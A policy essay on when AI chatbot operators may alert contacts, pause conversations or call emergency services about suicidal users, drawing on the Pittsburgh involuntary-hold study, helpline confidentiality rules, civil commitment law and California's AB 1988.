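On a modest reading, a method is evidence-based if tests show it recognises the same signs in a conversation as clinicians do. Operators can meet this standard, at least for explicit statements. They could also use validated questions, such as the screening questions Sona's clinicians ask, but researchers validated those on medical patients, who may answer differently from chatbot users. If "evidence-based" meant able to predict who will attempt suicide, operators could not comply. Hanson knows of no highly accurate method that works at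 scale outside clinical settings. Spittal and colleagues found that the algorithms they reviewed fully met only one of 12 accepted principles for a screening programme.

The modest reading suits the action these laws require. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, so c is small and even a slight chance of danger justifies showing it. The same evidence would not justify telling the user's family or calling the police. If legislators extended these laws to such alerts, they would need to demand much better evidence of accuracy.

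Lawmakers could start by requiring operators to publish how many real emergencies their detectors miss and how many flags are false, using tests that include hints, dark jokes and mentions of past crises. Most current laws require operators to report how many users they refer to crisis services. A high number could mean that many users are in danger or that the detector is too sensitive, and it excludes everyone the detector missed.

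Detection requirements can also conflict with privacy laws. Flagging someone for suicidal thoughts means inferring something about their health, and laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict how companies use such inferences. Vermont's H 814 requires companies to get consent before they collect or share sensitive data, and lets people withdraw that consent later. Hanson warns that if users who turn to chatbots for mental-health support refuse or withdraw consent, developers may have to train their detectors without data from the people they most need to recognise.

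## Whether intervention without consent helps the person

Even a correct alarm is worth raising only if the response helps the person. An alert about a suicidal user can lead to a phone call from someone who is worried, a visit from the police, or confinement in a locked ward. Researchers know most about the effects of confinement.

### A natural experiment in Pittsburgh

Comparing people whom doctors confined with people they released reveals little about the effects of confinement, because doctors try to confine those in most danger. If more of the confined patients later die, confinement may have harmed them, or the doctors may have judged the danger correctly. A trial that confined people at random would settle the question, but it would be very hard to justify.

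*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines involuntary holds in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. People there who seem dangerous to themselves or others because of mental illness may end up in an emergency department, usually after a relative or a police officer reports them. A physician then has two hours to decide whether to hold them for up to five days. The next free physician takes each case, so chance largely determines who makes the decision. Physicians near the lenient end hold 64 percent of the people they evaluate, while those near the strict end hold 93 percent.

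The study covers 16,630 evaluations between June 2014 and the end of 2023. It includes only first evaluations of adults under 65, because hospitals sometimes match returning or elderly patients with a particular physician. It also compares patients only with others who arrived at the same hospital at a similar time, when the same physicians were on duty.

Suppose 10,000 people see one group of physicians, and another 10,000 see physicians whose tendency to hospitalize is ten percentage points higher. By the study's estimates, the second group hospitalizes about 830 more people, and about eight more of its patients die by suicide or overdose within three months. If the two groups of physicians differ in no other way that matters, the extra hospitalizations caused about one death per hundred.

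This method measures the effect only on people whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would release, about 43 percent of those evaluated. If physicians released these patients, about 11 in every 1,000 would die by suicide or overdose within three months, compared with about 21 if physicians hospitalized them. Hospitalization would also raise the number charged with a violent crime from 33 to 59 per 1,000. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 2 to 18 extra deaths and about 4 to 48 extra people charged per 1,000.

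The study doesn't estimate how hospitalization affects patients whom every physician would hospitalize, and they may well benefit from it. In an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, Welle accepted that confinement may be quite helpful in clear-cut cases (Aftab, in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*). A man who has just told a chatbot that he will end his life tonight might be one of those cases. But clear cases may be rare in practice. One doctor told Welle that he "rarely" felt certain at the end of an evaluation.

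### Why confinement might do harm

Someone can lose his job after a few days in hospital because he often gets no chance to call his employer. In the borderline cases, hospitalization reduced earnings by an average of $1,128 in the following quarter, mostly among people who stayed longer than five days. It also raised homeless shelter use in the first month by 1.5 percentage points among people who had not recently stayed in a shelter. Relatives may refuse to take back someone a doctor has declared dangerous, or he may not want to live with the person who reported him.

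In these cases, patients lost income and housing, but hospitalization did not measurably increase their use of outpatient care or make them more likely to fill prescriptions for antipsychotic drugs. This is some evidence against the argument that a brief intervention gives doctors a chance to offer treatment.

Another possible explanation is that drug users lose their tolerance in hospital and then overdose when they return to their old dose. Emanuel and colleagues found little support for this, since the rise in deaths was clearest among people without a diagnosed drug problem. However, they counted suicides and overdoses together, so their main result does not show how much of the increase was suicide.

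### How far to trust the result

The writer Freddie deBoer demanded the study's retraction in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. According to Welle, deBoer credits his own hospitalization with saving his life.

One of deBoer's main objections is that the hospitalized patients were sicker to begin with. They were, but this does not undermine the estimate, because the study compares all patients who happened to see a strict physician with all those who happened to see a lenient one, hospitalized or not. The two groups were similar on the characteristics the county recorded, including prior emergency visits and the reason for the evaluation. As deBoer points out, they could still differ in ways the county did not record.

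DeBoer is more convincing when he argues that physicians can affect patients in ways other than hospitalizing them. Perhaps physicians who send more people home are also better at calming a frightened patient or arranging help outside. Their patients might do better for that reason, and the study would wrongly attribute the difference to hospitalization. Emanuel and colleagues reply that other doctors treat the patients once they are admitted, but that doesn't account for the patients who went home. Even if deBoer is right, the figures would suggest that seeing a physician more inclined to hospitalize made borderline patients worse off, though not that confinement was the reason.

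The method also assumes that strict physicians would generally hospitalize any patient whom lenient ones would. This assumption might fail if one physician worries most about suicidal talk and another about aggression. The study tested it by comparing how physicians treated different groups of patients, and found that those who were strict with one group tended to be strict with others.

DeBoer also objects that deaths were too rare to support the conclusion. The result is statistically significant, but a few more or fewer deaths could change the estimate considerably, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The work had not been peer reviewed when Welle gave his interview, which he said was normal for economics at that stage.

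It's also uncertain how well the result applies elsewhere. Physicians in the county hospitalized 78 percent of the people they evaluated, perhaps partly because a former patient had shot people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors hospitalize fewer people, the borderline patients may be more seriously ill and have more to gain. Rules also differ between states, with North Carolina requiring two physicians to agree and Florida allowing the police to start a 72-hour hold. In reply to a reader of their summary, *A Danger to Self and Others* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), the economists wrote that effects almost certainly vary between programs.

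### Suicide after discharge

Critics of involuntary treatment often point out that suicide is especially common just after people leave psychiatric hospital. Self-harm follows a similar pattern. Based on figures from Spittal and colleagues, about a third of the patients who harm themselves in the year after discharge appear to do so in the first four weeks.

A high suicide rate after discharge does not by itself show that hospitals cause suicide. Doctors admit people when they are at their worst, and many would be in danger over the following weeks wherever they were. A hospital might even prevent some deaths and still have a high rate after discharge. It might also keep someone safe for a week and then release him into the same situation, delaying the danger without causing it. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what happens to similar people who are not admitted.

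Researchers often study whether intervention without consent helps by adjusting for differences between patients, such as age and diagnosis. A Californian study cited by Emanuel and colleagues used this approach with people who came to emergency departments after harming themselves, and found no clear evidence that hospitalization reduced the risk of suicide. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes a German study of more than 145,000 admissions, in which patients on unlocked wards were less likely to attempt suicide than matched patients on locked ones. But staff may have put people on locked wards because of warning signs they didn't record.

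When Emanuel and colleagues directly compared hospitalized and released patients in the Pittsburgh data, they found no significant difference in deaths. They found harm only when they used the chance assignment of physicians to patients. The direct comparison might have missed the harm because hospitalization helped the clear cases and harmed the borderline ones, or because the doctors' choice of whom to admit hid it.

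Feeling coerced may matter as well as the hospital stay itself. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jordan and McNiel, in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after discharge. Here too the cause is uncertain, because the patients in the worst state may be the most likely both to resist admission and to attempt suicide later.

### Helplines with different rules

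Telephone helplines have faced the chatbot's problem for decades. They too know a person mainly through words, and they have reached different answers.

| Helpline | When it may act without the caller's consent | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| 988 Lifeline (US) | Imminent risk that the caller will not or cannot reduce, or an attempt under way | Imminent-harm exception |
| CALM (UK) | A suicide attempt under way, or life-threatening self-harm | A narrower imminent-harm exception |
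| Samaritans (UK) | Incapacity, an adult at risk of harm, or danger to others | Incapacity exception |
| Trans Lifeline (US) | Never by calling the police or emergency services | Consent-only rule |
| Samaritans NYC (US) | Never | Consent-only rule |

The 988 Lifeline has moved toward persuasion but still permits force. It tells counselors to consider every available alternative before requesting emergency services, and it requires its centers to find out which local services could replace a call to 911 (988 Lifeline, 2024). When the network replaced its 2011 policy, it dropped the term "active rescue" for dispatches without consent. But Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis-line director, told Mad in America, a publication critical of psychiatry, that the new policy was "not that different" in practice.

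Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line for transgender people, does not involve the police or emergency services unless a caller explicitly agrees, its staff say in *Unveiling the Risks of 988 with PsychForce Report TV*. The organization's *The Problem With 988* (2024), an advocacy report based on a survey and interviews, calls for an end to interventions without consent on every line.

Samaritans, the best-known British helpline, keeps calls confidential, with a list of exceptions. It has traditionally allowed volunteers to call an ambulance for a caller who seems incapable of making rational decisions. The list also covers adults at risk of harm, which in British services generally means people whose care needs leave them unable to protect themselves. Samaritans says plainly that it will call the emergency services without consent to protect somebody else. None of these exceptions clearly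 covers a competent caller who endangers only himself. Samaritans NYC, a hotline with a similar name, promises never to act without consent.

CALM's *Helpline confidentiality policy* lets staff act without consent when a suicidal caller is already carrying out a plan, but only if he has already told them enough for the emergency services to respond. Samaritans also says it cannot send help to someone who has not shared his details. A caller to these lines can therefore talk about suicide and, in practice, prevent a visit by withholding his address. If an AI company adopted CALM's rule, its users would have less protection from unwanted intervention than CALM's callers, because someone logged in to a chatbot has usually given the company an email address, and perhaps a payment card, before the crisis began.

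### How often 988 sends help, and what nobody has compared

About 1 percent of people who call 988 get an emergency visit they did not agree to, according to data from the network's administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, reported in CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* The data cover about two million calls between 2019 and 2023, and only some of the more than 200 local centers contributed (*Data Suggest Only 1% Of People Who Call 988*). At that rate, the calls led to about 20,000 such visits.

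The 1 percent figure includes many people who call 988 about loneliness, grief or a bad week, and counselors have no reason to send anyone to them. Among callers at imminent risk, the share who get an unwanted visit must be considerably higher.

No study appears to compare deaths among similar callers to lines with different policies. Such a study would be difficult because callers choose their line, and those who fear the police may choose Trans Lifeline for that reason. Anonymous callers also can't be followed up. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* reports that early data on suicide show some improvement since 988 began. But the network also provides a great many ordinary conversations, and a national trend can't separate their effect from that of emergency visits.

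The Pittsburgh method might help researchers study 988 dispatches. If 988 assigned each call to whichever counselor was free, and some counselors requested dispatches more readily than others, researchers could compare what later happened to the callers each group handled. They would need to link calls to death records, which would itself compromise the callers' privacy. The result would also apply only to borderline calls, but a change of policy would affect those calls most.

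### When the police arrive

In *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention that may involve police?* (2022), Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers 988, acknowledges the "questionable efficacy" of a police response for preventing suicide. It defends intervention partly by arguing that people usually remain ambivalent about dying. Ambivalence is a reason to reach the person quickly, but not a reason to send a police officer rather than a nurse. The argument is stronger for the mobile crisis teams that 988 prefers, where they exist.

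The 988 Lifeline also accepts that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people. Officers may force entry, and a frightened or confused person may resist them. Even a calm visit can reveal the crisis to neighbours or housemates. In Allegheny County, police take people to the emergency department for evaluation, so a worried mother's report can lead to a hospital admission.

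These burdens fall more heavily on Black people, who make up 13.5 percent of the county's population but about 27 percent of those whom physicians evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. The figures do not show why. Black residents may have had less access to care before a crisis, or others may have been quicker to see them as dangerous. Either way, a chatbot that alerted the authorities at the same rate for every group could still do more harm to Black users if police and hospitals treat them worse.

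Trans Lifeline makes a similar argument about transgender callers. A company that sends the police cannot control how an officer will treat a transgender woman, and the chat may give its model no sign that she has reason to be afraid. If she has said so, the company has specific evidence that a police visit could hurt her. She may also be right that a friend would help more.

### Whether people stop confiding

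An alert system also affects people who never trigger an alert. If they know that mentioning suicide could bring the police, some will not mention it, and the chatbot then loses its chance to help them.

Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Yeh, a law student there, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that fear of intervention without consent keeps people from seeking help. They say people speak more openly to chatbots partly because the companies generally do not call the police. They warn that making companies liable for suicides would push them toward blunt responses, such as cutting off a conversation or giving the 988 number at the first sign of distress.

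There is reasonable evidence for part of this. Vibrant Emotional Health's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) reports that American adults remain worried about police involvement and involuntary hospitalization, even though emergency visits are rare. In a February 2026 briefing, Samaritans reported that members of its panel of people with relevant personal experience found chatbots private and less judgmental, which made it easier to open up. But Samaritans also raised serious concerns about the safety of chatbots, and a feeling of privacy is only one reason to confide in them, since they are also free and available in the middle of the night.

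Miers and Yeh also cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, which supports their argument, concedes that the survey relied on users' own accounts. The survey also does not show how many of the 30 would have kept quiet if Replika had been able to alert someone. The article adds that roughly half of people who die by suicide had denied suicidal intent to their doctors within about a month of their death. Shame or a settled wish to die could explain these denials just as well as fear of being locked up.

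None of this measures how much people would hold back from a chatbot. OpenAI could test that more directly by offering Trusted Contact, its opt-in alert feature, to a random half of users first and comparing how often the two halves discuss suicidal thoughts.

Sophie Rottenberg's case suggests the opposite. ChatGPT repeatedly urged her to seek help, but suggesting a helpline was not enough for her. Miers and Yeh also say that a helpline number is often inadequate, and that it can shame or frustrate people who already know it exists. But they want chatbots to listen better and bring in trained people when needed, whereas Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, asked whether the company should have alerted someone.

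Whether alerts would save lives overall depends on how many people they silence. Let t be the share of people in danger whose deaths an ordinary conversation with the chatbot prevents, a the further share whose deaths an alert prevents, and d the share who stop confiding because of the alerts. If people who stop confiding get no other help, alerts save more lives only if

(1 − d)(t + a) > t, or equivalently d < a/(t + a).

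If conversation with a chatbot prevents two deaths per 1,000 people in danger and alerts prevent one more, alerts save more lives as long as fewer than a third of these users stop confiding in the chatbot because of them. If conversation prevents only one death per 4,000, alerts save more lives even if almost 80 percent stop confiding. These figures are invented, and the assumption that users who stop confiding get no benefit could be wrong. Reiley thinks her daughter would have confided more in other people without the chatbot. If so, a user who stops confiding in it may be better off.

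The consent-only rule largely avoids this problem, because people who know that an alert requires their authorization have no reason to fear one they haven't authorized. But coverage can obscure this. In its report on Trusted Contact, NDTV asked what happens if the machine is now "a mandatory reporter", although the feature affects only adults who opt in. Users who read such coverage may become more guarded with ChatGPT even if they never switch the feature on. Those who do opt in may also hold back later, if they no longer want their contact alerted.

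### From a locked ward to a message

The harm that Emanuel and colleagues found came from confinement and the lost wages and housing that went with it. A text message to a friend does not by itself cause either loss, so the Pittsburgh study does not show that a company should never alert anyone. A message is milder than confinement but may still do harm.

Emanuel and colleagues also estimated the effect of being brought in for evaluation, which is closer to a visit than hospitalization is. Before most people reach a hospital, a county official decides whether a caller's account justifies bringing the person in. The county assigns these officials at random, and some approve 73 percent of requests while others approve 95 percent. Using this variation, the study found no significant change in deaths or violent-crime charges. But the estimates were very imprecise and in the direction of harm,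 so they cannot show that a visit is safe. Most people sent for evaluation were also hospitalized, which makes the effects of evaluation and hospitalization hard to separate.

A message to a relative can also lead to a visit. Relatives made 49 percent of the reports in the study, and 63 percent of those about borderline patients. If a chatbot tells a woman that her brother is suicidal, she may call the county because she does not know what else to do. Officials approve 84 percent of such calls, and physicians hospitalize 78 percent of the people they evaluate, so roughly two in three calls might end in confinement.

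Suppose that one relative in 20 who received a message made that call, and that every person confined as a result was a borderline case. Hospitalization would then cause about one extra death for every 3,000 messages. The messages would still save lives overall if they otherwise prevented one death per 1,000 sent, but at one per 10,000 they would cause more deaths than they prevented. The Pittsburgh study provides an estimate only of the harm from hospitalization, and nobody has yet published a measurement of how many deaths such messages prevent.

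A friend the user chose may be less likely to make that call than a relative the company found, because the user can pick someone who will come and sit with her. Dr. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist at an Indian hospital group, told NDTV that a therapist decides when and how to involve someone else, ideally always with the patient's consent. The therapist can ask the patient who would help and who would make things worse, while a company that alerts someone without asking the user has to guess.

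There is even less evidence on ending a conversation, the mildest override. Miers and Yeh argue that cutting someone off can deepen distress, and Saltz and Leibowicz gave the same warning, but neither measured how often this happens. A company could test this cheaply by comparing users whose chatbot ends the conversation with users whose chatbot keeps talking and offers to connect them to a person. It would need to consider whether it could ethically leave anyone in the first group.

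## How an emergency exception can be kept narrow

Because there is so little evidence that alerts save lives, any emergency exception should be worded narrowly. Medical law, the helplines' policies and Feinberg's theory together suggest ten conditions, each guarding against a particular abuse.

| Condition | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|
| Grave and irreversible harm | Overriding people because of bad habits or minor injuries |
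| Imminence | Acting while there is still time to ask or persuade |
| Incapacity, or a specific doubt about voluntariness | Overriding a considered choice because others dislike it |
| No known advance refusal | Ignoring people who foresaw the situation and decided |
| Failure of milder steps | Using force because it is quicker than talking |
| The least intrusive effective act | Sending the police when a phone call would do |
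| A fixed end | Turning a rescue into lasting supervision |
| A human decision | Letting one software error reach thousands of households |
| Notice to the person | Acting behind someone's back |
| Outside review | Leaving the company to judge its own conduct |

A rule with all ten conditions permits much less than the plain imminent-harm exception. Requiring a specific doubt that the person is acting voluntarily turns that exception into soft paternalism, and honouring advance refusals lets people opt out of it.

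### How each condition can be stretched

A rule written to prevent suicide can easily be stretched to cover other harms. Heavy drinking, disordered eating and gambling can all end in death, and many people who injure themselves do it to cope with distress and don't want to die. The rule is harder to stretch if it names death and permanent serious injury instead of only "harm".

A reviewer can stretch the meaning of "imminent" because the risk never falls to zero. She can say that a man who has been suicidal for months "could act at any time", which will be true every day. She should have to write down when she expects the harm and why nobody can ask for his consent before then. An outsider can check an entry like "tonight, once his flatmate has left" against the conversation much more easily than one like "high risk".

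Doubt about whether a choice is voluntary can be extended to everyone in pain. To prevent this, the reviewer should have to cite evidence other than the wish to die, such as drunkenness, a false belief or a sudden reversal of what the person said last week.

If only a known refusal prevents an override, a company has a reason to avoid learning about refusals. It could give users no way to record one and then truthfully report that it had found none. The condition must therefore require a setting that users can find and use to record a refusal, and require the AI to check that setting before every override.

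A company can also arrange for milder steps to fail, for example by having its chatbot paste the same helpline number ten times instead of seriously trying to persuade the user. A better test than counting attempts is whether someone offered the user help he might plausibly have accepted, such as a trained person joining the chat.

The rule requiring the least intrusive effective act depends heavily on what counts as "effective". A message to a friend might go unread, so a nervous company could always conclude that only calling the police would be effective. Since no intervention is certain to work, the rule should count an act as effective if it has a reasonable chance of success in the time left.

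A message can't be recalled the way a physical restraint can be ended, but the company can end its involvement by sending only one message and letting the flag on the account expire. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Situating Vulnerability* that chatbots should respond to a situation instead of classifying a person as vulnerable, so that the assessment lapses when the situation does. Otherwise, a user who had one terrible night might be watched more closely for years.

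Human review can become a formality. A reviewer with two hundred flagged cases to clear in a shift will tend to approve what the software recommends, especially if she sees only the excerpts it selected. If reviewers almost never reject a flag, they are probably approving cases without judging them.

Companies will want an exception to notice when a warning might prompt the person to act sooner. That is sometimes a good reason, but a company could give it for almost anyone who has refused help. A reviewer who delays notice should record why, and the person should learn afterwards exactly what was said, to whom, and when.

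Outside review is weak if the company chooses the reviewers or gives them only totals. Reviewers need to read a sample of individual cases, including some in which the company did nothing, because otherwise they cannot find emergencies the company missed.

### What happened to the limits on civil commitment

For half a century, American courts and legislatures have tried to limit a comparable power, the power to confine people for psychiatric treatment, and some limits have worked much better than others.

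In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court heard the case of Kenneth Donaldson, whom Florida had kept in a state hospital for almost 15 years after his father asked for his commitment. Donaldson had repeatedly sought release, the hospital had given him little treatment, and a jury found that he was not dangerous. The court ruled that a state cannot confine a nondangerous person "without more" if he can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. It also held that a confinement that began lawfully must end once its basis no longer exists.

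The ruling made danger central to commitment but left room for broader grounds. The court did not decide what "more" would be enough, such as whether a state could confine a harmless person to treat him. It also accepted that someone can be a danger to himself simply because he cannot avoid the ordinary hazards of life outside an institution.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother had asked Texas to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Supreme Court ruled that states need "clear and convincing" evidence to do this. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" was too low, because a person facing confinement should not bear half the risk of a mistake. He also rejected proof beyond reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet it.

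That standard still applies to long commitments, but not to the first hours of an emergency. In California, a police officer needs only probable cause to start a hold of up to 72 hours for assessment. An AI company's emergency exception would resemble this first stage, which requires the least proof. Even so, alerts that were right only about 9 percent of the time would look very weak in any court, though the court would require proof of danger, not proof that the person would die that week.

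The 72-hour hold comes from a 1967 California law that replaced indefinite commitment with a series of deadlines. Doctors can extend the hold by 14 days, and by another 14 if the person is still imminently suicidal. After about a month, suicidal danger alone no longer justifies holding them. The deadlines have mostly survived, but some hospitals stretched the 72 hours by not counting the night or two a patient might spend in an emergency department before reaching a psychiatric facility. In 2022 legislators specified that the 72 hours begin when someone first detains the person.

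The same law allows confinement for "grave disability", which can lead to a conservatorship, where someone else makes decisions for the person. A conservatorship lasts one year, and a court may renew it. For decades, "grave disability" covered people whose mental disorder left them unable to provide for their food, clothing or shelter. SB 43, a 2023 law, added people who cannot look after their personal safety or necessary medical care. It also made severe addiction a qualifying cause, even without another mental disorder. Counties could delay the change until January 2026, and most did.

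SB 43 defines personal safety as the ability to survive safely in the community without involuntary detention or treatment. This definition closely follows language that the Supreme Court used in *O'Connor* to limit confinement, but in SB 43 it helps justify confinement.

### Why some limits held

The limits that held were mostly ones that an outsider could check. Anyone can tell whether 72 hours have passed, and a judge who was not part of the original decision applies the standard of proof. The Supreme Court based that standard on the Constitution, so state legislators cannot lower it when public opinion changes.

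"Grave disability" had none of this protection. Legislators could rewrite the definition by majority vote, and they were under pressure from families and mayors who saw people dying on the street while doctors said the law did not let them act. Disability-rights groups opposed widening the definition, but the people it would wrongly confine were harder to point to, because a death after doctors release someone is more likely to make the news than a three-day hold without good reason.

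Even fixed wording leaves room for judgment by whoever applies it. The physicians in the Pittsburgh study all worked under the same legal standard in the same county, but they differed widely in how many people they held.

An exception can be widened for good reason. SB 43's supporters thought the old definition was wrong because it let people deteriorate until their lives were in danger, and a rigid rule would have preserved that mistake. But legislators had to argue for SB 43 in public and vote on it, whereas an AI company can widen its exception by editing a policy page. The conditions can bind a company that would rather ignore them only if they are in a statute or in a contract that the user can enforce.

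### California's AB 1988

In 2026, California legislators considered writing such an exception into law for the mildest kind of override. AB 1988, introduced by Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, would have required companies to suspend a companion chatbot's conversation after repeated talk of suicide or violence (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026).

The trigger was a "credible crisis expression", which the bill defined as a statement that reasonably indicates an "intent or desire" to harm oneself or others, judged from context and not from keywords alone. The definition did not mention how serious or imminent the harm must be, or whether the user could decide for herself. A woman who writes that she sometimes wants to hurt herself when work is bad has expressed a desire, though she may have no plan and be in no danger that night. Pellerin had passed on feedback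 that the definition might be too broad, and the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988* (2026) suggested refining it so that low-risk remarks would not lead to pauses. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, made the same objection and added that human review could expose users' sensitive conversations.

After the first such statement, the chatbot would have had to show a warning that acknowledged the user's distress, encouraged him to contact a person and offered links to 988. The warning would also have told him that a second such statement within 72 hours would stop the chat. That would have given him a chance to explain a joke, but it would also have shown him what to avoid saying if he wanted to keep talking. If the chatbot had asked whether he was still thinking about suicide and he had honestly said yes, his answer could have counted as the second statement.

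The pause would then have lasted until a human moderator had read the statements in context, chosen a course of action under the company's published policy, and recorded the reasons. The original bill, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), called for a 20-minute pause with no human involved. When Pellerin amended the bill in April, she added the human decision but removed the 20-minute limit. The amended version required no particular training for the moderator and set no deadline, so someone who wrote his second message at three in the morning might have waited until the office opened.

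A large company could have afforded a deadline. If 2 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users live in California, and 0.15 percent of those show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, that is 27,000 people. If a third of them made a second statement within 72 hours, moderators would have 9,000 pauses a week to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 40 full-time staff. The bill's wider definition would add cases, but probably not more than OpenAI could afford to review.

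The bill set almost no conditions on stronger overrides. A company's policy could include cancelling the account or notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill did not dictate an outcome. A company could have complied without ever alerting anyone, and apparently also while calling the police about every user it paused.

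The enforcement rules would have encouraged more pauses. Someone injured by a violation could have sued for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. A company would have broken the law by failing to pause after a second statement, but might not have by pausing a user over a misread joke, so a cautious company would have made its detector very sensitive.

Outside review would have consisted of an annual report from companies to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in 2028. Companies would have listed the statements they detected, the length of each pause and how they responded. They would not have had to report how many detections were false or what happened to the users. The Assembly Committee on Health also pointed out that state law allows the office but does not require it, so a later administration could close it.

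AB 1988 almost certainly died without a Senate vote. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 14 to 0, and it reached the Senate on May 21, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026). But Pellerin cancelled three committee hearings in June, including one on the day CCIA was due to testify, with the last cancellation on June 26. Policy committees had until July 2 to report bills (California State Senate, 2026), and a bill that misses this deadline generally cannot go further that session, according to GovBuddy. The session ended in 2026, so reviving the idea would require a new bill.

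### Is cutting off the conversation a harm?

The bill's findings described a pause as a "proportional" safety measure. According to the findings, people in a suicidal crisis often ruminate and think narrowly, and interrupting them can make the feelings less intense. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which sponsored the bill, argued that timely human intervention can reduce the danger within minutes. That argument supports connecting the person with another human, but a pause alone leaves them with silence and a link they may already have ignored.

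Xu and colleagues give two reasons to expect harm from restricting what chatbots will discuss. Users may move to unsupervised systems, and a chatbot that starts responding coldly can hurt people whose distress comes partly from not being believed. They present no new data, and they argue against a blanket restriction on everyone, which is broader than a pause after a warning. Still, both effects seem likely here. A man locked out of ChatGPT can open another app within a minute, and that app may have weaker safeguards.

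Whether ending a conversation helps the user depends largely on what the chatbot would have written next. The Assembly's privacy committee listed lawsuits in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged suicide, including one over a four-hour conversation with a 23-year-old Texan who then died. Ending that conversation early might have helped him. But a company that can detect the danger well enough to pause a chat can also use that signal to change how its chatbot responds. If the chatbot then handles the crisis better, the user loses more when the chat is paused.

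AB 1988's pause would also have stopped all conversational replies. A user who had changed his mind could not have asked for directions to the nearest hospital or for help explaining his symptoms to a doctor who spoke another language. A less harmful version would keep such help available, bring a trained person into the chat immediately, and restore the chatbot after a fixed number of minutes if nobody was available.

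### Combining consent with an exception

There are two ways a company could give weight to consent and still help some people who never gave it. With an opt-out, the exception covers everyone except those who have recorded a refusal. With a graduated default, the company may take only the mildest steps without prior permission.

The opt-out protects people who never thought about the matter while respecting the choice of those who did. Its main difficulty is timing. If a refusal takes effect at once, a man can record one in the minute he decides to die. If it takes effect after a week, the company can ignore his wishes until then, as though he had signed a Ulysses contract agreeing in advance to be overridden. A waiting period could be justified as time to find out whether he is choosing freely, but only if it is short and users know about it beforehand. Most people who never thought about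 the matter would also have named no contact, so many alerts would have to go to the emergency services.

A graduated default avoids these problems by limiting what the company can do. Ending the conversation is the lowest rung, but it may do more harm than its position suggests. A better default would be for a trained employee to read the flagged conversation and write to the user, who could then decline to talk. He would lose some privacy to a stranger, but nobody he knows would hear about it. Since a false alarm would do little harm, under the threshold formula the company could act even if only a small share of alarms were true. However, a user who declines gets no help beyond what the chatbot can offer.

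The choice depends heavily on how often a true alert prevents a death. Suppose that of 1,000 users in real danger, 50 have authorized alerts, 100 have refused them and 850 have never answered. Under both designs an employee writes to the user first, but only the opt-out would allow alerts about the 850. If 9 percent of alerts are true, alerting someone about all 850 would also mean about 8,600 false alerts about other users. If one true alert in 50 prevents a death, the opt-out saves 17 more people, with about 500 false alerts per death prevented. If only one in 1,000 does, it saves about one more person, with roughly 10,000 false alerts per death prevented.

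Until someone measures that effect, the graduated default is the safer choice for users who can respond. A company could ask all users whether they want alerts, follow their answers, and apply the default to those who never reply. If trials then showed that alerts save many lives, the case for the opt-out would be stronger.

The graduated default does not suit people who cannot respond. An unconscious driver needs the AI to take control of the car, which is an act at the strongest level. The limit on strong acts should therefore apply only while the person can respond.

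### The three test cases under the full conditions

In the version of case A used here, a coherent man who has not authorized any intervention tells a chatbot at 10 p.m. that he will end his life tonight and wants nobody told. In case B, the driver of a borrowed car loses consciousness on an empty road. In case C, a woman has signed a refusal of any call for help, even if she might die, and then has a heart attack and collapses while wearing her watch. The table shows who would apply each condition and what the result would be.

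| Condition | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | Reviewer: met | Software: met | Software: met |
| Imminence | Reviewer: met | Software: met | Software: met |
| Incapacity or specific doubt | Clinician: often not met | Software: met if the driver ignores the alarms | Software: met if she does not respond |
| No known refusal | Reviewer: met | Designers: met, as the car holds no record of this driver | Operator: not met, so no call |
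| Milder steps failed | Clinician: met if he turns down live help | Software: met after warnings | Not reached |
| Least intrusive act | Clinician: a crisis team before the police | Designers: a gradual stop | Not reached |
| Fixed end | Crisis team: ends with its assessment | Driver: ends when she takes over | Not reached |
| Human decision | Clinician, with a supervisor | Designers and regulator, in advance | Operator |
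| Notice | Clinician: beforehand, unless she records a reason | Software: alarms first, a report afterwards | Operator: a report if she recovers |
| Outside review | Independent clinician | Regulator, from the car's records | Independent reviewer |

In Case A, whether the exception applies depends on what the clinician learns. If the man agrees to talk to her and mentions that he has been drinking since he lost his job that afternoon, she has a specific reason to doubt his choice and may send a crisis team if he will not accept other help. If he is sober, has thought about his choice for a year and explains his reasons calmly, her only reason to doubt it is the wish to die itself, and the exception does not apply. It also does not apply if he refuses to talk to her and his messages contain no sign of confusion.

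Many people will find that result hard to accept, because he may be severely depressed and he may die. Anyone who would send help anyway has to drop the condition about voluntariness and defend hard paternalism. If the condition stays, the exception would seldom allow a company to alert anyone about a coherent user, so in practice it would be close to the consent-only rule.

If the alarm in case A is false, perhaps because he was quoting a song, he can explain this to the reviewer before anyone else hears of it. If a crisis team has already arrived, it should leave once it has spoken to him. The company should then tell him whom it contacted and why, correct what it told them, and delete the flag. It should also pay him compensation if it broke its own conditions, but it cannot undo the visit, which his neighbours will have seen.

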